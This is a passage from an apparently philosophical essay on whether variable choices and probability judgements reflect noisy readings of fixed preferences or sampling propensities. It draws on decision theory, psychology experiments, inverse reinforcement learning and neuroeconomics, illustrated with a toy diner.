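The random utility model also allows relabelling. We can call *u* the diner's preference and the random addition an error, or we can say that the total is what she wants at that moment. Icard attributes a third reading to McFadden, in which the random addition represents the observer's uncertainty about her utility. And if 73 of 100 customers order the eggplant, perhaps nobody is choosing at random, and 73 of them would order it every time. This last possibility is mimicry, because we could distinguish it from random choice by asking each customer again.

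In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) consider only variation within one person, and they deny that every random utility model describes a rational individual. Their example is a politician who tosses a coin each day to decide whether to act as a republican or a socialist. They propose a test that sets a cut-off between 0 and 1 and, for each menu, counts an option as chosen if its probability is at least that fraction of the most likely option's probability. A person passes if these choices could come from maximising a preference, which may be incomplete. One person is at least as rational as another if she passes at every cut-off where the other does.

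Anyone who follows Luce's rule passes at every cut-off, because each option has the same strength on every menu. The diner whose three rotating rankings produced a cycle chooses one dish from each pair twice as often as the other. She passes at cut-offs up to one-half, where both dishes count as chosen, but fails at higher cut-offs, where only the one she chooses more often counts.

Ok and Tserenjigmid also apply an index based on this test to people who usually pick the best option but sometimes slip and pick at random. As slips become more frequent, the score first falls and then rises, because someone who picks every option equally often behaves exactly like someone who is indifferent, and indifference is perfectly rational.

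The test takes only choice probabilities as input and, by design, requires no assumption about where the randomness comes from. It is therefore widely applicable, but it gives the toy diner the same score whether 44 per cent of her orders are mistakes or none are.

### Pictures, sentences and memories

In *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), the psychologist John Anderson argued that a class of theories faces this kind of difficulty. Psychologists were debating whether people imagine scenes in a format like pictures or in one like sentences. Anderson pointed out that behaviour tests a representation only together with the processes that use it. One can translate any theory's representations one-to-one into another format, then replace each process with one that translates them back, does the original work and translates the result into the new format. The new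 theory predicts the same behaviour as the original.

Two clerks work out the cost of orders. One writes down the price and the quantity and multiplies them. The other writes down their logarithms, adds them and converts the sum back. They always report the same cost, so nobody can tell from their answers which clerk uses logarithms. The same is possible with any other format, as long as the translation into it preserves every distinction and the clerk can carry it out. Anderson concluded that, without decisive physiological evidence, psychologists could not establish which format people use.

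Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn published replies in 1979. An important objection is that translation takes time, and response times are behaviour too. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object, they take longer the further one drawing is rotated from the other, as we would expect if they turn a mental picture at a steady speed. A theory on which they revise a list of sentences can also predict this, but only if the theorist stipulates that they revise it in small steps. Pylyshyn wanted theories to match the steps people go through as well as the answers they give.

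A defender of Anderson can adjust the assumed speed of each step, since nobody knows the speeds in advance, but would have less freedom to do so if we had independent evidence about the basic operations. The clerks still have different numbers in their notebooks, so this is mimicry even if their reports never reveal the difference. The same is true of two diners who choose the same dishes when only one of them has a stored preference ordering.

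Aronowitz sees a related division in theories of memory. On one view, experience leaves a trace that we decode when we remember. On another, we retain a disposition to construct the episode, and we construct it afresh each time. She acknowledges that expressing both views in one formalism would take some work. Until someone does, they are better candidates for mimicry than for relabelling.

Her other example concerns people who want different things as they get older. They may gradually learn what they wanted all along, or they may have the same dispositions throughout, which lead to different behaviour as their circumstances change. Here it is less clear that the two sides need to disagree about any mechanism.

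### Beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10

Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief* (2000) raises the problem for credences. Representation theorems in decision theory show that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, with some set of probabilities and utilities. This does not establish that those probabilities are her credences, or that her credences obey the laws of probability.

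Zynda replaces each probability *p* with a degree of belief *b* = 9*p* + 1, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10. The walker's 0.7 for a dry afternoon becomes 7.3, and her 0.3 for rain becomes 3.7. These add up to 11, but her degree of belief that one or the other will happen is 10, because she is certain of it. Her beliefs therefore violate the laws of probability, even if we divide them all by 10.

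He also changes the rule by which she values an act. She multiplies each possible utility by her degree of belief, adds up the products, and then subtracts the plain sum of the utilities:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Walk without umbrella | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 7.3 × 10 + 3.7 × 0 − 10 = 63 |
| Walk with umbrella | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 5 | 7.3 × 5 + 3.7 × 5 − 10 = 45 |

The new values are always nine times the old ones, so both rules produce the same preferences in every possible case. No choice could show which rule the walker uses.

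The laws of probability are supposed to be a standard of rationality, and the walker satisfies them under one labelling and violates them under the other. Yet the relabelling looks as harmless as converting 20°C to 68°F, which nobody thinks are rival hypotheses about a room. The toy diner is in the same position with respect to IIA once her propensity changes with the menu.

Zynda concludes that the theorems support the standard if we treat talk of numerical credences as a useful way of speaking, or treat only comparisons of confidence as real. Otherwise we also need further considerations, such as simplicity, to show that the representation with probabilities is the true one.

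Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), are more pessimistic. They argue that the theorems can neither establish what credences and utilities are nor justify the rules of rationality that govern them. Defining credences as the probabilities in the theorem would rule out Zynda's alternative, but it would also guarantee that a person's credences obey the laws of probability, so obeying them would be no achievement. The numbers also need not measure any state that a psychologist would recognise as her confidence.

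Icard offers a different reply to Zynda. If the walker imagines rain 30 per cent of the time, that frequency is a fact about her, and we can't convert it into 3.7 and still be describing the same thing. Icard accepts that the question of whether her credences ought to obey the laws of probability then doesn't arise, and he suggests that norms should instead concern which of her mental models she uses and how many samples she draws. This reply works only if credences are sampling propensities. The structural theorist rejects the corresponding assumption about preferences.

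### What she wants and how she goes about getting it

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer a person's goals from her behaviour, often so that an AI system can help her achieve them. They describe her goals with a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask what happens when we don't know how rational she is. They model her as a reward function and a planner, which converts any reward function into a policy, a complete list of what she does in each situation. The planner therefore contains all her skill and biases.

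Their first theorem has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward function there is a planner that connects them, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. So if we place no restriction on planners, behaviour tells us nothing about what a person wants. Take a diner who always orders the eggplant from the short menu and the Xi'an noodles from the long one. All of these descriptions fit her:

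| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Tastier dishes | Fairly well, but decoys sway her |
| Nothing at all | She would place the same orders whatever she wanted |
| To order exactly what she orders | Perfectly |
| To avoid ordering what she orders | She always does the worst thing by her own standard |
| Less tasty dishes | As in the first row, but in reverse |

A preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the second, third and fourth descriptions, though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that the shortest program for the diner's policy is 1,000 bits long. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits her produces this policy, so no such pair can be much shorter than 1,000 bits. Turning the policy into any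 of the three contrived pairs takes only a few extra bits, for example to add "and she wants nothing", so these pairs are among the simplest that fit her.

The argument assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. It also assumes that the policy is deterministic, that any function from rewards to policies counts as a planner, and that the programming language is a reasonable one, in which a few basic operations (such as picking the action with the highest reward) have short programs. In an unreasonable language, the sensible pair could be written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that penalise slow programs, and argue that the contrived pairs do well on these too.

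To show that simplicity favours the contrived pairs over the sensible one, they also need the sensible pair to be considerably more complex than the policy, and they conjecture that it is. A full account of someone's tastes and biases would have to specify, for instance, how strongly an arbitrary number affects what she will pay for chocolate and for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias differ between cultures and even within one person. Nobody has found a simple method for separating wants from errors.

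These points show that the sensible pair is complex, but the policy is complex too. If people pursue fairly stable tastes by biased methods, the shortest program for their behaviour might combine those tastes and methods. The sensible pair would then be about as simple as the contrived ones. A similar argument would undermine the preference for ordinary laws in physics, since we could describe the whole history of the universe as an initial condition and add laws that do nothing. Few people would conclude that simplicity gives us no reason to prefer ordinary laws. The comparison isn't exact, though, because we want laws partly to tell us what would have happened in other circumstances, and a policy already includes what the person would have done in them.

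The reversed pair in the last row of the table doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program. It's also unclear which version would be shorter. A program that maximises fullness is about as long as one that minimises hunger. But if we read the second as a reward for hunger and a planner that always seeks the lowest reward, it describes someone who wants to be hungry and keeps failing.

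### Looking inside, or assuming more

A rival pair can be a case of mimicry or of relabelling, depending on how literally we take it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to match his bet. She may want his money and be estimating her chances from her own cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be judging from his confidence that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. The algorithms differ, because one uses Alice's cards and the other uses Bob's behaviour. Inspecting the algorithm would reveal which she wants, provided we knew what its variables stood for. Watching her play a game in which she knew Bob's hand would also help.

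The diner who wants nothing and the diner who wants to order exactly what she orders are harder to tell apart. Both might choose by going through the same list of menus and orders. If so, nothing in the mechanism makes one description right and the other wrong. This case is much closer to the dispute between the structural and dispositional models.

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, show how much the conclusions depend on which assumption we add. They consider an observer who sees someone's choices, but not the rewards she receives, while she is still learning what she likes.

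Suppose first that the learner has "no regret", meaning that her average loss from not always choosing the best option shrinks to zero. An observer who assumes that her latest choice is her favourite will then do almost as well as she does. But no method can reliably recover how much better the favourite is. A learner may settle on the eggplant whether it is slightly or far better than the noodles.

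Suppose instead that she follows the softmax rule and her estimates converge on the true rewards. She keeps ordering the noodles 27 per cent of the time, and an observer can infer the size of the gap between the rewards from that frequency. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the rewards themselves from her choice frequencies, once their total is fixed.

Even a series of connected choices can leave the rewards ambiguous. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour in a fixed environment determines rewards only up to a "potential", an amount that depends on the situation the person is in. Suppose a diner first chooses a restaurant and then a dish. We can add 5 to the reward of every dish at the noodle bar and subtract 5 from the reward of walking in. Every complete evening has the same total reward as before, so she behaves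 the same way. The new rewards only mimic the old ones, because a change in the environment can expose the difference. If the kitchen sometimes closed after she arrived, a diner who truly disliked walking in would start to avoid the place.

For a single choice between two dishes, the observer still has to know the noise scale to infer the rewards. If the rewards add up to 1 and the noise scale is 1, then frequencies of 73 and 27 per cent imply rewards of 1 and 0. If the noise scale is 2, the same frequencies imply 1.5 and −0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also describe the softmax rule as a model of a person's inability to maximise her true reward, which makes the orders for noodles mistakes by assumption. A dispositional theorist could use the same rule without accepting that description.

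## Can data on choices and judgements decide?

Data on choices can rule out some versions of both models. The simplest evidence concerns regularity, the rule that adding an option to a menu never raises an existing option's share of choices.

The toy diner obeys this rule. Suppose the restaurant adds Lanzhou noodles, with a value of 4.0, to the eggplant at 5.2 and the Xi'an noodles at 5.0. As with a fixed set of rankings, the third dish can only take orders away from the other two, and the Xi'an noodles' share falls from 44 to about 40 per cent. The argument holds for any distribution of her readings, not just the bell curve, as long as her readings of the first two dishes follow the same distribution whether or not the third is on the menu.

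Decoys have the opposite effect. In the experiment by Huber, Payne and Puto, adding a decoy raised the target's share. Wedell used only menus of three gambles, but regularity limits those choices too. Under regularity, adding a decoy can't raise the share of either A or B, so A's share with the decoy near A and B's share with the decoy near B can't add up to more than 100 per cent. If nobody chooses the decoys, the total exceeds 100 per cent whenever more people switch towards the decoy's target than away from it, and Wedell found that more people did switch towards it.

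These results refute a structural model whose noise is independent of the menu. They do not refute the model of Howes and colleagues, because in that model each new option gives the chooser new comparisons. The dispositional model is likewise consistent with the results only if the propensity depends on the menu. Violations of regularity therefore rule out any formula that implies regularity, whether the formula is interpreted structurally or dispositionally.

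### Two guesses from one person

In a study reported in 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then asked them without warning for a second guess. Some people gave it immediately and others three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone, which Steegen (2014) describes as a "wisdom of crowds" within a single individual. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as a guess from another person would have, and a guess three weeks later helped about a third as much.

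A made-up example shows why the delay matters. Suppose a person's guesses are 6 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The average squared error of one guess is 6² + 8² = 100. If her first and second guesses vary independently, averaging them halves the second term and reduces the error to 36 + 32 = 68. If the two guesses have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because she still remembers her first answer, the error falls only to about 94. Averaging in more guesses would not reduce the 36 that comes from her bias.

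The experiment tests part of the mathematics, because if people put everything they know into their first guess, a second would add nothing or make the average worse. But the structural and dispositional models both predict that averaging two guesses helps. On the structural model, a person has a settled estimate, and two noisy readings locate it better than one. On the dispositional model, the person's opinion is the whole spread of guesses they are prone to make, and two draws represent that spread better than one. Vul and Pashler could measure the improvement because the airports question has a right answer. Nobody can check the average of two dinner orders in the same way.

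### Varying an answer on purpose

In both models, a changed answer results from sampling. People who change their answers deliberately would be a problem for this assumption. To look for such people, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students ten choices, each between two lotteries. A four-sided die determined the prize, which was in tokens worth five cents each. One hard choice was between a lottery that paid 38 tokens on three faces and 77 on the fourth, and a lottery that paid 16 tokens on two faces and 94 on the other two.

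In the first part of the experiment, the repetitions of a question were far apart and the students didn't know about them. In a later part, seven of the questions came three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. The percentages are the shares of students who changed their answer to at least one question of each type:

| Type of question | Far apart | In a row, announced |
|---|---|---|
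| One lottery never pays less than the other | 6% | 0% |
| One lottery is clearly better | 3% | 6% |
| Neither is clearly better | 90% | 70% |

The small numbers in the first two rows conflict with the toy diner's formula, in which choices vary more when the options are closer in value. One question offered 17 tokens for certain or a lottery that paid 17 on two faces and 18 on the other two. The difference in expected value was only half a token, but just 6 per cent of students varied their answer. In two hard questions the difference was 7.25 tokens, and 39 and 48 per cent varied when the repetitions were far apart. Ease of comparison evidently matters as well as value, as it does in the models of Natenzon and of Howes and colleagues. A dispositional theorist who used the toy formula would have to revise it in the same way.

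A structural theorist can easily explain why answers change between distant repetitions, since the student reads her preferences afresh each time. Changes between announced repetitions are harder to explain, because a student who knows she is looking at the same question has no obvious reason to change the answer she has just given.

The toy diner may nevertheless keep taking readings. Suppose she orders three times in a row. If she takes a new reading of each dish every time and forgets the old ones, she changes her order at some point in about 74 per cent of runs. If she averages each new reading with the earlier ones, she changes it in a little over a third. In the experiment, between 33 and 48 per cent of students varied their answer to any given hard question in the announced repetitions. So for people this close to indifference, continued sampling could produce roughly the observed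 variation even if they had no wish to vary their answers.

Continued sampling doesn't explain what else the students did and said. In one repetition of each question in the first part, they could let a simulated coin choose for them, for a fee of one token. At least once, 29 per cent of them did. Someone who only wants the better lottery gains nothing from the coin that she couldn't get by picking either one at no cost, unless it is worth five cents to her to avoid deciding. In a questionnaire at the end, most of the students who had varied their answers in a row said that they had done so deliberately, and they typically mentioned hedging or diversification. (They may have been making sense of their behaviour after the fact, since nothing depended on what they wrote.)

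One randomly chosen decision determined the students' payment for these questions, so a student who picked each lottery at least once had in effect chosen a mixture of the two. Agranov and Ortoleva describe a kind of caution that would make such a mixture attractive. Suppose a student is unsure how to weigh risks. By one standard the first lottery is worth $10 to her and the second $6, and by another the values are reversed. If she always goes by the less favourable standard, each lottery is worth $6 to her, but an even mixture is worth nearly $8 by either standard.

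This student may have a stable preference for the mixture and know that she has it, so "misread preference" is the wrong description. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that varied choices always come from misreading, but not against the idea of a stored ordering, which could rank mixtures along with everything else. Nor does it favour the dispositional model, because if she alternates in order to hedge, she is carrying out a plan, and her answers are not draws from a propensity to rank one lottery above the other.

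How much variation is deliberate remains uncertain. Agranov and Ortoleva point out that their data don't rule out tastes that fluctuate even between consecutive questions. *Deliberately Stochastic* cites similar behaviour outside the laboratory among applicants to German universities, who must submit several rankings of universities. Many submit conflicting rankings, although only one will count. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the laboratory result and found that neither task difficulty nor the load on people's attention could explain it. Variation was more closely related to conflicts between striking features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes. By contrast, Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate three explanations for choosing mixtures, and found that ordinary random variation in choice accounted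 for far more of them than either a real liking for mixtures or the lack of a settled preference.

### Misremembered days and adjusted counts

Noise and sampling come closest to a real contest in explaining judgements of probability. People tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of common ones. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts explain this by "probability theory plus noise". In their account, a person estimates the chance of rain by recalling a sample of days and reporting the proportion that were rainy. Because her memory is unreliable, she misreads each day with probability *d*, counting a dry day as rainy or a rainy one as dry.

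*The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that she reads the days correctly and then adjusts the result, because a small sample is a poor guide. If she recalled a single day and it was rainy, the plain proportion would be 100 per cent, which nobody should believe. The model adds a small number, β, to both the count of rainy days and the count of dry ones. With β equal to 1, a single rainy day leads to an estimate of two-thirds. This is the best estimate for someone who starts by treating all probabilities of rain as equally likely. Other values of β correspond to other starting assumptions.

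Suppose she draws rainy days with probability *p* and recalls *N* days. Her average answers are

Misreading: (1 − 2*d*) × *p* + *d*

Adjustment: (*N* × *p* + β) / (*N* + 2β)

The two are equal whenever *d* = β/(*N* + 2β). For example, four recalled days and a β of 0.5 have the same effect as a misreading rate of 0.1. If *p* is 0.3, both models predict an average answer of 0.34.

They also agree about many patterns across different questions. Her average answers for rain and for no rain add up to 1 in both, as they should. But her answers for "rain and wind" and "rain without wind" together exceed her answer for "rain", because each of the two is pushed upwards separately. With the same *d* for all three questions, the excess averages 0.1. In people's judgements, some sums obey the laws of probability on average and others depart from them in the predicted direction.

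The models can even predict that people will judge a combination more likely than one of its parts. Costello and Watts assume that people make more errors with combinations, while Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer samples because each takes longer to check. Suppose that 10 per cent of days are icy and 9 per cent are both icy and frosty. With *d* at 0.1, the average answer for "icy" is 0.18. If she recalls only two days for "icy and frosty", the adjusted answer averages about 0.23, which is higher than the answer for "icy". A misreading rate of one in six for the combination gives the same average.

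The two models predict different estimates of conditional probabilities. Suppose 10 per cent of days are icy, 10 per cent are frosty, and 9 per cent are both, so the probability of frost on an icy day is 0.9. In one model, a person misreads one feature in ten. She correctly remembers 9 per cent of days as icy and wrongly remembers another 9 per cent as icy. Half the days she remembers as icy were therefore not icy, and those days were hardly ever frosty. Her estimate averages about 0.46. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, she recalls only days that were icy and adjusts the count as usual, so her estimate averages 0.82.

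Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about pairs of this kind, including "icy" and "frosty" for rare weather and "normal" and "typical" for common weather. In this experiment and a second one, their adjustment model fitted the average judgements better than the original noise model did. Individual answers didn't clearly favour either model, because which one fitted better depended on how many samples people were assumed to draw. The averages don't settle the question either, because a slightly modified version of the noise model makes the same predictions as the adjustment model, even for conditional probabilities.

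### Means and variances

In *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues therefore looked at how much people's answers vary when they face the same question again. Misreading happens before a person counts her samples and adjustment happens afterwards, and this affects the variation. Take an event that never occurs in her samples. If she misreads one day in ten, she sometimes counts an occurrence by mistake, so her answers average 0.1 and vary. If she reads correctly and adjusts, her count is always zero and her answer is always exactly 0.1. With four samples and the same numbers as before, the models predict:

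| Probability of sampling the event | Average answer in both models | Standard deviation, misreading | Standard deviation, adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If *m* is the average answer, the variance in the noise model is *m*(1 − *m*)/*N*. In the adjustment model it is

[*m*(1 − *m*) − *d*(1 − *d*)] / *N*

We can plot the variance of people's answers against *m*(1 − *m*) and fit a straight line. The noise model predicts a line through zero, and the adjustment model predicts one that starts below zero. Typing errors and misunderstandings would add variance and raise the line, so they could hide an adjustment but couldn't make one appear where there was none. The slope is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of samples people draw, so we can use it to estimate *N*.

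Sundh and colleagues applied this test to the two earlier experiments and two new ones. Each had between 59 and 111 participants, who answered every question three times. Three experiments concerned the English weather, and the fourth concerned future events such as an early general election. The line started below zero in all four. The slopes implied about three samples per judgement in two experiments and six or seven in the others.

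This is good evidence that people adjust their counts, though only at the group level. The effect was statistically significant for 76 of the 323 individual participants, which is unsurprising with three answers per question. Misreading moves the average and the variance along the same curve, so the test can't detect it, and Sundh and colleagues accept that people may both misread and adjust. A rival theory, in which noise affects a transformed scale of probability, can also produce a line that starts below zero, but only for some settings. The results are stronger evidence against the many models that add the same amount of random error to every judgement, because those models predict a flat line, whereas people's answers vary most near the middle of the scale.

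The noise model and the adjustment model differ on whether a distortion comes before or after the count. They can mimic each other's predictions, and better data have gone some way towards separating them. But the result doesn't show which part of the person is her credence. Nor does the noise model belong to the structural account and the adjustment model to the dispositional one, although Zhu and colleagues hold that the brain samples without representing probabilities. Suppose a person samples rainy days with probability 0.3, adjusts, and gives answers that average 0.34. A structural theorist can say that 0.3 is an underlying credence that her answers report imperfectly. A dispositional theorist can say that her credence is 0.3 because that is her propensity to sample. Both accept the adjustment, and both predict the same variances.

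### When a rule looks like noise

A structural theorist might try to measure how badly people misread their preferences by fitting a model with a noise term to their choices. Economists often interpret fitted noise this way. But a diner might order eggplant on four fixed days of the week and noodles on the other three. Nothing about her orders is random, yet a waiter who ignores the day would see her choose eggplant 57 per cent of the time and might conclude that she resembles the toy diner.

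Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, show that this can happen with real data. ("Structural" here refers to a method of estimation, not to the structural model of preference.) They used four studies in which 1,650 people repeatedly divided money between two assets, at prices that changed from round to round. Each asset paid in a different one of two equally likely states of the world. For each person they fitted a noise term and a utility function with two parameters, one for general caution about risk and one for extra sensitivity to disappointing outcomes.

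They then separated two reasons why the function might fit badly. A person's choices may be inconsistent, so that no sensible utility function could explain them all, or they may be consistent but follow a pattern that this family of functions can't express. Both kinds of misfit predicted higher fitted noise. Among 208 people with no detectable inconsistency, those whose choices were further from that family still had higher noise estimates.

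The relationship also held when Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi estimated it from three of the studies and used it to predict the fitted noise of people in the fourth, a representative Dutch sample. The two kinds of misfit together explained 82 per cent of the variation between people, and inconsistency alone explained 33 per cent. They also simulated investors who first secured up to ten tokens whatever happened and then put the rest of their money into the cheaper asset. Their average noise estimate was 0.217, compared with 0.034 for equally consistent investors whose preferences belonged to the fitted family.

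Some of the fitted noise seems to reflect imperfect execution. People who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability had lower noise estimates, but their preferences did not reliably differ from other people's. Most of the link between ability and noise overlapped with how consistent people were. But fitted noise is not a count of mistakes, and a structural theorist who treats it as one may misread a coherent policy as poor access to one's own mind. A dispositional theorist may likewise describe someone who follows a rule as having a random propensity.

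Noise in people's responses can also make a stable preference look unstable. People often choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. Many psychologists concluded from this that people have no stable preferences and construct them to suit each task. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, argue that this conclusion doesn't follow if choosing and pricing are noisy to different degrees.

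Suppose a gamble is worth $12 to someone, and we let her choose between the gamble and $14. If the noise in her choices has a standard deviation of $2, she takes the money 84 per cent of the time. If the noise in her prices has a standard deviation of $4, she prices the gamble below $14 only 69 per cent of the time. She looks more cautious when she chooses, although the gamble is worth $12 to her in both tasks. With symmetric noise, a stable preference requires only that both percentages fall on the same side of 50. Results for a group can vary more widely, because its members have different preferences.

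O'Donoghue and colleagues examined 323 experiments from earlier research and 424 from two recent studies. People looked more cautious in their choices than in the prices they gave in 72 per cent of the first set and 80 per cent of the second. Yet even under the strongest of three sets of assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20 per cent of the first set and 12 per cent of the second were statistically incompatible with stable preferences.

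With a more powerful test, however, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80 per cent of 84 groups of experiments. The recent studies had recorded both the choices and the prices of each participant, so the test could compare them directly by assuming that preferences and noise follow bell curves. The differences had no consistent direction, with choices more cautious in roughly half of the groups and prices more cautious in the other half. The rejections could also mean that the bell-curve assumption is wrong.

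If this test shows that people's preferences really differ between choosing and pricing, a structural theorist who wants a single ordering behind both has to assume a bias in at least one task. A dispositional theorist can say that a person has one propensity when she chooses and another when she sets a price. If preferences turn out to be stable, the result favors neither model, because the $12 could be a hidden value or the middle of the range of answers a person tends to give.

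### Does more sampling help?

Aronowitz suggests that, other things being equal, the structural reading is more plausible when a person's answers converge on her preferences as she draws more samples, and the dispositional reading is more plausible when a bias remains. In the simplest structural model, only noise separates her answers from her preferences, so more samples should bring them closer. If a bias remains however many samples she draws, the structural theorist has to describe the bias as well as the underlying preferences, and a complicated bias needs a complicated description. A dispositional theorist can treat the bias as part of the propensity.

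Aronowitz illustrates this with two statistical methods for drawing samples from a complicated distribution. Both take a random walk through the possibilities, in which each step depends only on the current position. In Metropolis sampling, the typical step length is fixed in advance, whereas in slice sampling it adapts to the distribution.

Suppose the diner imagines how the noodles will strike her tonight. The underlying distribution gives "dull" a probability of 0.49, "fair" 0.02 and "delicious" 0.49, and she begins at "dull". In a simple Metropolis walk, she considers moving one place up or down with equal probability, and stays where she is if the move would take her off the scale. She always accepts a move to a reaction that is at least as probable as her current one. Otherwise she accepts it with a probability equal to the new reaction's probability divided by the current one's, which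 for a move from "dull" to "fair" is 0.02/0.49, or about 4 per cent. On average she takes 100 steps to reach "delicious" for the first time. If she considers moves of one or two places instead, she takes about four steps.

In an idealised slice sampler, she picks a random height between zero and the probability of her current reaction, then chooses with equal chance among all reactions at least that probable. From "dull", the height is at most 0.49, so "delicious" always qualifies, and she reaches it in about two steps. This method doesn't require a step length. The output of the Metropolis walk depends more on the method and less on the distribution, so Aronowitz finds the dispositional reading comparatively more attractive there.

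But the bias of the Metropolis walk with short steps disappears if the walk runs for long enough. It then produces the three reactions in the proportions 49, 2 and 49, as the slice sampler does. In more than four out of five runs, though, the diner still hasn't imagined a delicious bowl of noodles after 20 steps. Whether her bias counts as lasting depends on how long she could reasonably go on, and the guide doesn't specify whether to judge her by 20 steps or by 20,000.

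Evidence about real people is mixed on whether sampling noise explains their choices. When one of two responses is correct 70 per cent of the time, people tend to choose it about 70 per cent of the time instead of always. Zhu and colleagues note that people choose it more often when the rewards are higher, as they would if they drew more samples. But when Agranov and Ortoleva repeated one of their hard questions with stakes ten times as high, half of the participants still varied their answers, much as before. The decoy effect was also stronger when people had more time to look at the options, whereas we would expect it to weaken if it were noise that further sampling removes.

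Surprisingly, Aronowitz's guide suggests that the noise model, which posits true probabilities plus noise, better suits the dispositional reading, and that the adjustment model, in which the brain samples without representing probabilities, better suits the structural one. In the noise model, the person who misreads one day in ten gives answers that average 0.34 however many days she recalls, so her bias is permanent. In the adjustment model, the bias shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 recalled days and the same β, her average answer is 0.302. Sundh and colleagues found a similar pattern across people, with less bias in those who seemed to draw more samples.

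Convergence is also weaker evidence for an underlying state than the guide suggests. As more balls drop through a Galton box, the heap they form gets closer to a smooth bell curve. This is the kind of convergence that suits the structural reading, even though the box stores no curve.

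## Can data on the brain decide?

Brain recordings can sometimes settle cases of mimicry by distinguishing between mechanisms that produce the same choices. *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making* (O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues, 2018) recommends using them this way because many models of perceptual decisions predict similar behaviour from very different mechanisms. Recordings may be less useful for relabelling, where theorists already agree about the mechanism.

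### An uneven test

Aronowitz argues that brain data could count against the dispositional model but not against the structural one, or at least not in the same way. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that the diner's brain contained a ranking of dishes and that her samples came from it. Her propensity to sample would still exist, but the ranking would explain her orders more simply.

Suppose a thorough search of the brain found no ranking. According to Aronowitz, this would not refute the structural model, because decision theory describes what a preference ordering does, not how a brain must store it. A list of outcomes with a "better than" relation between them is only our usual way of writing an ordering down. Many other arrangements could represent the same ordering, so it would be surprising to find this one in the brain. Decision theory also gives us no reason to treat an "explicit"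 ordering as more real than an "implicit" one.

Brain data can't falsify the structural model if the underlying ordering may take any form. But a theorist can make the model testable by adding a claim about that form, for example that certain neurons carry a value for each dish and that this value stays the same when the menu changes. It is therefore fairer to call the model incomplete than unfalsifiable, as long as its defenders are willing to complete it. If they respond to every failed search by saying that the ordering must exist in some other form, they end up with an ordering that exists only in how the diner tends to sample, which a dispositional theorist could also accept.

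### Neurons that track value

The search for stored values has focused on the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobes just above the eyes. In a typical experiment, a monkey chooses between different amounts of two juices. If it chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to it. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of neurons that such experiments have identified. Neurons in the first group each track the value of one of the juices on offer, those in the second track the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and those in the third track which juice it chooses. They do so whether a juice appears on the left or right of the screen.

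Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, examined how neurons respond to an option when the alternative changes. Harvard's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the result with a restaurant menu, where the neurons would respond to steak the same way whether the other dish was salmon or lobster. This is what we would expect if the brain assigned each dish a fixed value, as the structural model supposes. However, the experiment replaced one alternative with another and did not add a decoy to an existing pair.

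Other results make the neurons look less like a fixed record of values, because their firing adapts to the range of values available. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that grape juice is worth between 0 and 4 units in one session and apple juice between 0 and 10, and that the neurons for each juice fire between 0 and 20 times a second. Ten spikes a second then mean 2 units of value for grape and 5 for apple. A decision based only on comparing firing rates would go wrong whenever the ranges differed. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range doesn't change monkeys' preferences, so something in the circuit must correct for the adaptation.

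In *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016) found that these neurons become associated with a different juice when the context changes. The neurons also respond to the animal's current state. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) recounts that neurons that respond to the odour of a juice respond less after the animal has drunk its fill of it. These findings fit a circuit that works out values for each choice. They don't show where the monkey's tastes are between choices, or whether those tastes form an ordering.

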